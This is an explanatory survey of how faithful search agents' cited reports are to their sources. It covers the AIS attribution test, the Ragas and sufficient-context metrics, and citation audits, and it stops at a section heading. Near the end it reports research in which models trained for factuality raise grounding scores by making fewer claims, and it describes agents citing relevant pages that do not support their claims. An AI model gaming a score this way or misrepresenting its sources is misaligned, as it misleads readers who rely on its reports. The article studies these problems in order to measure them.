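# Faithfulness to retrieved sources in search-based language model agents

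## What does it mean for a search agent's report to be faithful to its sources?

A search agent is a language model that issues searches, reads the results and writes an answer or report from them, usually with citations. Companies sell longer-running agents as "deep research", and these can run dozens of searches across hundreds of documents to answer one question with a report of many pages. A report is faithful if the text the agent retrieved supports its claims and the report represents that text fairly. A faithful report can still be wrong, because its sources may be wrong. Reports can also be correct but unfaithful, in which case a reader who checks the sources may not find support for the claims.

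### From question to cited report

Early systems took few steps from source to answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind model that worked from the results of a single Google search. The system passed the user's question to the search engine unchanged, showed the model as much of the resulting pages as would fit, and had it write a short claim followed by a quotation from one page. A constraint on the output forced the quotation to match the page word for word. A reader could check the answer by comparing the claim with the quotation, both of which were short.

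Reports are longer now, and the path from page to sentence has more stops on it. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into planning the queries, acquiring information, managing a memory of the findings so far, and generating the answer, with the system looping through these until it has enough. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, lay out one industrial pipeline in enough detail to follow a fact through it. The system writes a plan and a list of tasks, each of them a search query plus a note on what to look for. For each task it retrieves a large number of documents, reads them in batches and extracts the snippets that bear on the task. Every snippet carries an identifier computed from the web address of its page. The system then merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, dropping duplicates and weak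 evidence and keeping the identifiers. If gaps remain, it searches again. At the end it composes the full report from the mini-reports and turns the identifiers into a list of references. (Separate agents do these jobs, though the definition of faithfulness is the same either way.)

So the final writing step works from a summary of a summary. The identifiers are kept throughout, so a reader can trace a sentence back to a page, but they don't establish that the page supports the sentence.

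Some systems write an answer before they retrieve any sources, though their citations look the same as those of systems that search first. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and sorted the methods that draw on outside sources by when the system gets the evidence. In 58% of these methods, the system searches first and writes from what it found. In 18%, it writes an answer first and then looks for sources to attach. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents, and in a few, the model decides to look something up while writing.

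A language model can write before searching because training encodes many facts in its weights, a store researchers call parametric memory. Each claim in a report can therefore come from either parametric memory or the retrieved text, meaning the passages, snippets or pages that the search returned and the model saw. The finished sentence doesn't show which source it came from. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, warned that the boundary blurs when a model uses both. They also cite an early measurement of ChatGPT working from memory alone, in which it gave correct or partly correct answers about half the time and only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

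Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, give the example of a hiring office that asks a model about a candidate's qualifications and supplies the résumé. The candidate looks weaker than they are if the answer omits an important item, and stronger if the model adds a fact from memory that isn't on the résumé. To test whether models were relying on the supplied text or on memory, Lee and colleagues had annotators change well-known facts in Wikipedia passages so that they conflicted with the models' training. Grounding scores fell by 4.7 points on average. They suspect that the models' existing knowledge interfered with their use of the new text.

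### The "According to P" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a Google paper by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), gives the most careful account of what it takes for a text to support a sentence. Its standard is called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence s is attributable to a source P, which might be one paragraph of Wikipedia or several, if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" at whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen. Any competent speaker can apply this test.

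The test is hard to apply when the meaning of s depends on the conversation around it. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system replies that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The test can't be applied to that last reply by itself, because a hearer wouldn't know who "he" is. Adding the name isn't enough, since "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for one year and false for all the others. In context, the reply means that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, which one can check against a source.

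Rashkin and colleagues call the rewritten sentence an explicature, a paraphrase with the same truth conditions that a reader can interpret with nothing but the date in hand. (The date matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago".) Write E(c, s) for the explicature of s in context c, where c holds the preceding text and the time. The full definition then has four conditions:

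1. The system supplies P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in context c, so that E(c, s) exists.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition: a declarative sentence that needs no context beyond the time. Questions don't qualify.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)".

Reports contain many sentences that need this treatment. A reader can't check "The rate fell by half the following year" without working out from earlier paragraphs which rate and which year it means. Rashkin and colleagues also found that the order of work matters. Their annotators had to decide whether they understood a sentence before seeing the source, because people who can see the source use it to fill in whatever the sentence left vague, which a reader who never opens the links can't do.

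The Harrison sentence passes. The Wikipedia paragraph gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, but not his age, so the hearer has to subtract. Rashkin and colleagues allow that, along with other short chains of reasoning over the source.

It is less clear how short the chain of inference must be. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for "The Fellowship of the Ring", "The Two Towers" and "The Return of the King", and the sentence being judged says the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, which the source specifies for only one. Rashkin and colleagues say that judgments may differ on this case and do not resolve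 it.

Annotators can disagree about whether a document supports an answer when it refers to a person mainly by surname. For one system answer about an award to Ann Veneman, the source document used only "she" and "Veneman", and three of five annotators refused to call the answer attributable. In a similar case about the musician John Mayer, annotators accepted a document that mostly used his surname alone, but the two authors who served as experts did not. Small additions are easier to judge. A page that says the New York subway opened in 1904 does not support "late 1904", even though the subway did open that October.

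The generic hearer is an idealization, and real annotators bring their own background knowledge. They still agreed with each other on attribution in 88% to 92% of paired judgments across four datasets. They agreed with the experts, who tended to be stricter, 78% and 86% of the time on the two datasets tested.

### Grounded, attributed, true, cited

AIS defines one relation, between a sentence and a source. Each claim in a cited report raises four questions, which people often confuse. A claim is *grounded* if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not the report cites anything. It is *attributed* if the specific source cited for it supports it. It is *true* if it accurately describes the world. It is *cited* if a link or footnote follows it, which is the only one of the four properties a reader can check just by looking at the report.

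Suppose an agent has retrieved three pages: the encyclopedia paragraph on Harrison, a page about Liverpool Football Club that mentions the musical "Carousel" without giving its date, and an imaginary fan page that dates "Wonderwall Music" to 1969.

| Claim in the report | Page cited | Grounded | Attributed | True | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderwall Music" came out in 1968 | Encyclopedia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
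| "Wonderwall Music" came out in 1968 | Liverpool page | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Wonderwall Music" came out in 1968 | None | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Carousel" dates from 1945 | Liverpool page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Wonderwall Music" came out in 1969 | Fan page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "Carousel" row is a real example, and a person wrote it. In a reference answer for a question-answering dataset, the writer dated the musical to 1945, but the passage attached to the answer mentioned the musical without dating it. Rashkin and colleagues suppose that the writer had seen the date somewhere else. People often include information that is missing from the source they are given. When the same annotators rated human-written news summaries, only 54% of the ones they could interpret passed AIS, partly because journalists rely on the photograph, the headline and what a sports reader already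 knows.

The table leaves out one odd combination, in which a claim is attributed without being grounded. This can happen when an agent cites a URL from memory, without opening the page, and the page happens to support the claim.

Evaluations tend to measure whether claims are cited because this is the easiest property to count. When Câmara and colleagues score their system's reports, 20% of the score is the share of claims with a citation, and another 10% is the share of citations with a verbatim excerpt. Neither figure depends on whether the excerpt supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of 14 language models that write research reports, shows why counting citations is a poor substitute for checking that support. The models consistently produced working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measured dimensions for every provider.

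A missing citation is weak evidence that a claim is unfaithful, because some claims don't need one. *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, collects the uncited factual claims in a report but leaves out common knowledge, opinion and vague statements. The remaining claims are roughly the source-dependent ones, which a reader has no good reason to accept without a source. Writers also often cite once for a whole paragraph. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) allow for this by having annotators check earlier sentences and reference lists for a sentence's citations.

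Even Wikipedia, which most people would call well sourced, contains claims that its cited pages don't support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check claims in 1,485 biographies, after confirming that it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Among claims from body sentences that cite an openly accessible page, 26.5% had no support in the cited text. In the introductions, 19.3% of claims had no support in the rest of the article. Few of these claims are likely to be invented, since many of the articles rely on books and paywalled journalism, and the evidence may be in a source that the checker could not open or under a citation on another sentence.

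AIS does not assess whether a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and to ignore relevance to the question. They regard checking a statement against a known source as a necessary but insufficient part of fact-checking, and they want the source evaluated separately. Li and colleagues add that judging truth directly is hard for all but the most basic queries, while attribution gives readers what they need to judge for themselves. Annotators can check attribution by comparing two texts, but they would need to do further research to decide whether a statement is true. Separating the two also helps with diagnosis, since an agent that misreads good pages needs a different repair from one that accurately reports bad pages.

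An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of "Fahrenheit 451".

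Arguably, a strict hearer would reject these. The Red Bull page reports a slogan, so "According to this page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings" is a stretch. The raters accepted it, although their comments suggest they knew the claim was false. Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in the format. If the search finds no page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. Articles do exist that debunk the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and the model answered that question correctly.

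### When every sentence has support and the report still misleads

Sentences that are each faithful to a source can still misrepresent it when they are put together. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows that this happens even in summaries that consist entirely of text copied from the source. In one example, a news story explains that most climbers who attempt Everest don't reach the top but do leave thousands of pounds of trash, so an Indian army team plans to go up and collect some of it. One summarizer copied the sentence about failed climbs and the sentence about the clean-up, which begins "That's why", but skipped the part about trash between them. Its summary therefore implies that the army is cleaning the mountain because climbers fail to reach the top. Another system joined two fragments so that more than 200 climbers appeared to have died cleaning up trash,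 when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

Human annotators labelled 1,600 such summaries from 16 systems and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. Most of the problems resembled the Everest example. In 15.4% of the summaries, a pronoun or similar phrase had no clear referent, and in 10.7%, a connective such as "but" appeared without the text it was meant to connect to. Wrong references (3.9%) and false connections (1.1%) were less common. AIS would reject many of these summaries, since a sentence with no clear referent fails before it is checked against the source. But another 4.9% of the summaries had every reference and connective intact and misled readers only through the choice of what to copy.

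A definition of faithfulness that checks each sentence separately cannot catch omissions. Suppose a report with sentences s₁ to sₙ counts as faithful when each sᵢ is attributable to its source Pᵢ. If a sentence is deleted, the others still pass, as long as the deletion doesn't change what they refer to. A report can therefore leave out every finding that contradicts its conclusion and still count as faithful, and an empty report counts as faithful too.

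A checker can catch a lost qualification by comparing a sentence with its source, but only if the checker is strict enough. For example, someone asked GopherCite whether microwaves destroy the nutrients in food. According to the page it quoted, microwaves "usually" spare nutrients and "in some cases" may help retain them, though nobody is likely ever to know all the effects. The model's answer began with "No" and mentioned the possible benefit without the "in some cases". Raters marked the answer as supported. Each such loss is small, but a long report can contain many of them, and they tend to make it sound more certain than its sources.

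Search agents have more opportunities for this because they work from extracts. An agent may extract a snippet early in the process and leave out a caveat that appears two paragraphs later on the page. The snippet may then fully support the agent's eventual claim while the page as a whole does not, so whether the claim is supported depends on whether P is the snippet or the page. The formal definition of AIS takes P as given and doesn't settle this choice.

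Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject output that misrepresents its source by leaving out important context, and their instructions borrow a question from a journalists' handbook: would the source agree with this interpretation? They also had annotators rate each news summary as a whole, since two supported statements can together imply something the article never claimed. Annotators set aside 10% of the summaries from MatchSum, a system that copies sentences, as uninterpretable, but still passed 99.4% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues included MatchSum among their 16 systems and drew on the same collection of news stories, but their 30.3% is not directly comparable because it covers all 16 systems together and the samples differ. The two teams also asked annotators to look for different things, as Zhang and colleagues had a separate category for summaries that leave a biased or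 wrong impression.

Lee and colleagues define grounding so that omissions count against a response. They break text into atomic facts, so that "Napoleon is a French general" becomes one fact about his nationality and one about his rank. They call a response truly grounded if it includes every fact from the context that the question requires and no facts from outside the context. Recall is the share of required facts that appear in the response, precision is the share of the response's facts that appear in the context, and they combine the two into a single score. The résumé answer would score lower on recall because it left out a required fact.

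The list of required facts is hard to produce for open questions. Annotators wrote the lists by hand for 480 questions over Wikipedia passages, but nobody has such a list for an open question and a few hundred web pages, and two sensible people would write different ones. Benchmarks of misleading omission can avoid this problem by choosing cases with an obvious standard for comparison. For instance, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) judges news previews against the full article and keeps only stories rich enough for an omission to change how people understand them.

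Omission can also happen before the agent summarizes anything, if it never opens the pages that disagree. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed a pool of documents for each question and scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it favored. They compared the pool's average score with the average for the documents an agent actually read. When they tested a public research agent on 36 tasks, the average for its first two selections fell in a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the pool's average 49% of the time. Listing the same documents with the supporting ones first instead of the opposing ones shifted the average score of what the agent read by 0.58.

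Two documents are very few for an agent to read, and real search engines seldom separate results so neatly by side. With four rounds of search on medical review questions and other models doing the searching, the average error was 0.17, compared with 0.57 for the public agent. The mechanism is still plausible, because what an agent reads first affects what it searches for next. By the fourth round, 63.9% of paired runs that had started from the same query were issuing different queries.

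If a search agent reads only one side of an issue and reports that side fairly, it seems better to call the report faithful to its sources but misleading about the subject. Comparing the report with the retrieved text will never reveal this problem, so a reviewer would have to look at what the agent passed over.

### A note on terms

Papers in this area use terms inconsistently. Among the 134 that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 75% use "cite" for what they do with evidence, 62% use "attribute" and 13% use "quote", with much overlap and broadly the same goal. "Grounding" often meant only that a response contained the right answer, or that some passage entailed it. Lee and colleagues set out to replace that usage with a stricter one. "Attribution" can mean support from a source, but Li and colleagues also use it for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data. "Faithful" has the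 least consistent meaning. Work on summarization commonly uses it for text that the source entails, Zhang and colleagues also count misleading text as unfaithful, and Menick and colleagues use it for evidence that describes why the model made the claim, which they point out their method does not guarantee.

From here on, a text *supports* a claim if a careful reader would accept that the claim follows from it. "Grounded" and "attributed" have the meanings given in the table above. A report as a whole is "faithful" if the retrieved text supports its source-dependent claims and the report does not distort its sources through omission or changed emphasis. *Source use* refers to whether the cited page influenced what the model wrote, which some papers call "citation faithfulness".

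## How can an answer be relevant to the question and still ungrounded?

A sentence is relevant if it addresses what the user asked, and grounded if a source supports its claims. These properties are independent, so a sentence can have one without the other. People confuse them because an agent that lacks the evidence it needs usually still writes about the right subject.

### One question, four answers

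Suppose a user asks a search agent whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65. The agent finds only one source, a trial of 240 adults aged 40 to 60 whose blood pressure fell by a mean of 6 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). Here are four answers it could write.

| Answer | Relevant | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it lowers blood pressure in people over 65 by about 6 mmHg." | Yes | No |
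| "The one trial I found enrolled adults aged 40 to 60. Their blood pressure fell by a mean of 6 mmHg, but nobody over 65 took part." | Yes | Yes |
| "The trial enrolled 240 adults." | No | Yes |
| "The drug also prevents migraine." | No | No |

A reader would notice that the migraine answer is off the subject, and the sentence about 240 adults is useless but harmless. The confident "yes" is harder to catch because the cited page covers the right drug and the right outcome and includes the number 6. The reader has to notice that the participants were too young. The drug may well work in older people too, in which case the answer would be true, but the cited page still wouldn't support it.

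The answer that admits the gap is relevant even though it doesn't say yes or no, because it tells the user what the evidence covers and what it doesn't. An agent could also go further and write that the drug probably works in older people, given the result in younger ones. The trial supports the claim about younger people, and the wording shows that the agent inferred the rest.

In the example, the trial and the "yes" are both relevant to the question, but the trial does not support the "yes". An agent can therefore retrieve a relevant passage and write a relevant answer that the passage does not support.

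### Three scores for three relations

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) scores each of these relations separately. It takes a question q, the retrieved text or "context" c, and an answer a, and it needs no reference answer. A language model carries out most of the scoring steps.

For *faithfulness*, the model breaks the answer into a set S of short statements and decides which of them it can infer from the context. If V is the set of statements that pass, the score is

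F = |V| / |S|.

For *answer relevance*, the model reads the answer alone and writes n questions q₁ to qₙ that the answer might be responding to. A second model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method measures how close each one lies to the user's question:

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ).

For *context relevance*, the model picks out the sentences of the context that could help answer the question, and the score is

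CR = (number of sentences picked out) / (number of sentences in c).

The answer "Yes, it lowers blood pressure in people over 65 by about 6 mmHg" contains two statements, that the drug lowers blood pressure in this group and that the fall is about 6 mmHg. The trial supports neither, so F is 0. But a model guessing the question from that answer would write something very close to what the user asked, so AR should be near 1. The answer that admits the gap would score 1 on faithfulness, but a model might guess that it responds to "What did the trial find, and in whom?", which is further from the user's wording. The unsupported answer could well score higher on answer relevance.

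Es and colleagues say that answer relevance (AR) does not take factuality into account. Its formula does not include the retrieved context, c, so a developer could maximize AR without changing how often the sources support the answers.

Context relevance doesn't show whether the retrieved text answers the question either, because it measures the share of retrieved sentences that are relevant. If the agent retrieved only the sentence giving the 6 mmHg result, the score could be 1, and the question about people over 65 would still have no answer. A fifty-sentence review that answers it in a single sentence would score 0.02. The model's instructions are also ambiguous in this case. The model is supposed to extract any sentence that could help, but return "Insufficient Information" if it believes the context can't answer the question, so one model might extract the trial's result and another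 might extract nothing.

Es and colleagues tested the scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages by comparing two answers or two contexts at a time. The scores agreed with human annotators' preferences in 95% of pairs for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness pairs were fairly easy because ChatGPT wrote one answer with access to the page and the other without it, and the questions were about events more recent than its training data. Telling those answers apart is much easier than noticing that an answer has changed "aged 40 to 60" to "over 65".

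### Why ranking by relevance doesn't ensure support

A search engine ranks passages before the agent has written any claims, so it can only compare them with the query. The blood pressure trial would rank near the top because it matches the query on drug and outcome. If nobody has studied the drug in older people, the trial may be the best match available, since some passage always ranks first even when none answers the question.

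In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that "relevant" in retrieval research can mean anything from containing the answer to being on the same topic. They propose a stricter property, *sufficient context*, which a question Q and a context C have if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

The definition requires a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient. A context that says Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.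 A sufficient context can still be wrong, because the definition only requires that it yield an answer of the right kind.

A context is sufficient if it could support an answer to the question, and a system can check this before it writes. The "According to P" test of the previous section starts from a finished sentence and checks whether a source supports it. An agent with a sufficient context may still give an answer that the context doesn't support. The blood pressure trial is relevant but insufficient, so a reply based on it is grounded only if it says that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

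Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label pairs of questions and contexts so that they could apply the definition at scale. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then ran it on standard question-answering datasets. In Musique, whose questions require facts from several passages, 55.4% of the sampled cases had insufficient context. This is surprising because the dataset includes supporting passages, and its makers had marked the sampled questions as answerable.

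Retrieved text also made the 2024 models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Some of this change is desirable, since a model that has the evidence should answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient, and some when it was sufficient.

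The models also often answered correctly without sufficient context, in 35% to 62% of such cases. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of this, but they list other explanations. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. It may also supply one missing link from memory, or guess which reading of an ambiguous question the user had in mind. The drug question could be answered correctly in any of these ways. A model that knows some pharmacology would say "yes" and probably be right, and an evaluation that compared its answer with a reference answer would give it full marks.

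This affects what an agent should do when its sources fall short. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to choose when to decline, because declining whenever the context was insufficient would have thrown away correct answers. Their method raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%. That is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but this is less clearly the right aim for a cited report, because readers can't check a correct answer that the sources don't support. The agent would need to say that such an answer came from memory.

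### Useful answers and working links

The first commercial answer engines already gave answers that seemed useful but were not fully supported by the pages they cited. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023, sending each 1,450 queries. Human annotators rated how helpful and informative the answers seemed, then compared the sentences with the pages cited for them. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

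Perceived usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. The cited page nearly always supports copied text, but that text often has little to do with the question or the rest of the answer. The system in the drug example that replies "The trial enrolled 240 adults" has this problem. The correlation appears to be based on the averages of the four systems, which are too few to establish a general rule, but it does show that higher user ratings did not indicate more accurate citations among these products.

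Agents now write whole reports, and the best evidence on relevance and support in these comes from *Cited but Not Verified*, which the previous section mentioned for its main result. Hailey Onweller and colleagues published it in May 2026. They work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that makes none of the models in the test. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, then applied three tests to each citation:

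- *Link Works*: does the address return a readable page?
- *Relevant Content*: does the page address the same topic as the sentence?
- *Fact Check*: does the page support the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A program extracted the citations from each report and fetched the cited pages again, and a judge model applied the last two tests. Here "relevant" means relevant to the sentence that cites the page, whereas in Ragas it means relevant to the user's question, but in both cases relevance differs from support in the same way. The trial would count as relevant to the sentence "Yes, it lowers blood pressure in people over 65" but should fail the Fact Check.

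The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 81% and 96% on relevance and between 39% and 77% on support. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both, but among the other models, relevance predicted support poorly. GPT-5.4 ranked second of the eleven on relevance, at 93.7%, and ninth on support, at 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 cited relevant pages less often than GPT-5.4, at 83.9%, but cited supporting pages more often, at 54.2%. The three open models scored lower on relevance, at 61% to 69%, and produced a cited report for at most 40% of questions.

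Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agent could search. They capped the number of tool calls (requests to search or to open a page) and ran two models at seven settings.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
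| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance never dropped below 92%. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. It lost only nine points between 10 and 100. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, with models mixing up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

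### How much of the gap comes from the test

Several design choices lower the support score but barely change relevance. When a citation ends a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but an agent may also write two sentences of its own reasoning and then one sentence from a page. All three would be on the page's topic, but the page would support only the third.

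The program also scores each sentence separately against each page it cites. If a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, and both checks could fail. Liu and colleagues had avoided this by giving credit to citations that jointly support a sentence. In the search-depth experiment, an agent that has read more pages has more chances to combine them in one sentence, so some of the decline might come from denser writing.

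The Fact Check also gives a zero when the judge is uncertain or the page doesn't contain the fact. That is right for a test of support, but it means the score doesn't measure "factual accuracy", the paper's name for it. A score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the statements were false.

Truncation may also have made some supported claims look ungrounded. For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper does not say whether the Fact Check used the same limit. If it did, any fact from further down a long page would have counted as absent, even though the opening would still have been enough to show the page's topic. The evaluators reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with those decisions.

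The samples also look small. The models' rates of producing a cited report, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of one-thirtieth. A full set of 130 questions can't produce those figures, so each model may have answered only 30. The paper gives no counts or margins of error for the search-depth experiment either. The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from as few as 14 and 5 citations, respectively.

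So the exact percentages deserve little trust, though the direction of the result is more secure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58% under the same rules at 150 calls, so the rules alone don't force a score as low as 17%. GPT-5.4 might lose more than Claude to those rules if it combines more pages per sentence or cites less often, and the published figures don't show whether it does. But even the best result in the main comparison, under the most favorable reading of relevance, had a 19-point gap between pages on the right topic and pages that supported the sentence.

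### Faithful answers to nothing in particular

The opposite failure is an answer that scores well on faithfulness but doesn't address the question. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) produced an extreme case by accident. The study compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. As a baseline, GPT-4o-mini also answered the questions without any retrieved text.

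The baseline, which had no retrieved context, got the highest faithfulness score in the study, 0.978, while answers written from retrieved passages scored 0.893 to 0.902. For answer relevance, the baseline scored 0.287 and the other answers scored 0.658 to 0.701. Bal and Puhan explain that the software they used, DeepEval, scores faithfulness by looking for claims that contradict the context, and the baseline had no context to contradict. They describe the baseline's answers as generic biomedical prose. Some may also have been refusals, since the standard instructions told the model to say when its documents were insufficient.

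Elsewhere in the paper, Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim. Under that definition, and under the Ragas formula, an answer with claims and no context should score zero. The difference between "supported" and "not contradicted" also affects ordinary cases. A trial in adults aged 40 to 60 doesn't contradict the claim that the drug works in people over 65, because it didn't include them. A metric that counts only contradictions would therefore pass the confident "yes" from the drug example and the claim about migraine, so it is unsuitable for detecting errors hidden by an answer's relevance.

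Even with a sound metric, a model can raise its faithfulness score by claiming less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) shows this in experiments that rewarded small models during training for factuality, for covering the points in a rubric for a good answer, or for a mix of the two. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for factuality alone, its grounding accuracy roughly doubled, from 0.242 to 0.473, but its rubric coverage fell from 0.231 to 0.139 and its number of claims per answer fell from 21 to about 15. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 0.321 and lowered grounding accuracy to 0.101.

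In the same experiments, a smaller Qwen model trained with the factuality reward improved its grounding accuracy from 0.149 to 0.324 without losing any coverage, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But when it was trained for coverage alone, it made nearly twice as many claims, and its grounding accuracy fell to 0.082.

### Requiring both at once

A benchmark can prevent both shortcuts by giving credit only to answers that are responsive and grounded. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues at Google, introduced a benchmark that does this, called FACTS Grounding. It contains 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with instructions to answer from the document alone. Judge models decide whether each response is *eligible* (sufficiently addresses the request) and whether the document supports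 every claim in it that needs support. A response that fails either test counts as inaccurate.

Ineligible responses are typically vague. For example, a model asked to summarize the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report might reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report fully supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it.

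In the original version, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only when all three judges found it ineligible, so the rule removed only the worst cases. It lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 83.6%. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges and revised the judging instructions. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the lower scores since then don't mean that models got worse.

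Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

These figures are percentages of whole responses, and a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, a response with 15 claims would pass about 74% of the time. A model at the top of this table may therefore ground nearly all of its claims. The figures aren't comparable to the 39% to 77% in *Cited but Not Verified*, which are percentages of individual citations.

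Cheng and colleagues also tested the same models on questions that require web search, where a judge compares the final answer with a reference answer without checking the retrieved pages. The search and grounding rankings differ considerably. OpenAI's o3 answered 74.8% of the search questions correctly, more than twice its grounding score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest grounding score, answered 63.9% correctly. The tasks differ in length and strictness, so the gap between any one model's two scores is hard to interpret. But a developer who chose a model by search accuracy would not have picked the one whose answers were best supported by its documents.

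FACTS Grounding doesn't cover the situation in the drug example because it includes only requests that a model can answer from the provided document. The model never has to recognize that a document is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. Search agents face that situation whenever the evidence a user wants doesn't exist or the search fails to find it.

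## How is support for each claim measured?

To measure support, an evaluator splits the report into claims, decides which need a citation, links citations to claims, obtains the text of the sources, tests whether that text supports each claim, and combines the results into a score. Each step involves a choice, and evaluators who choose differently can give the same report very different scores. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics in the papers they reviewed, but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. The one designed for citations is ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and many later measures adapt its two scores.

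### From a report to pairs of claims and sources

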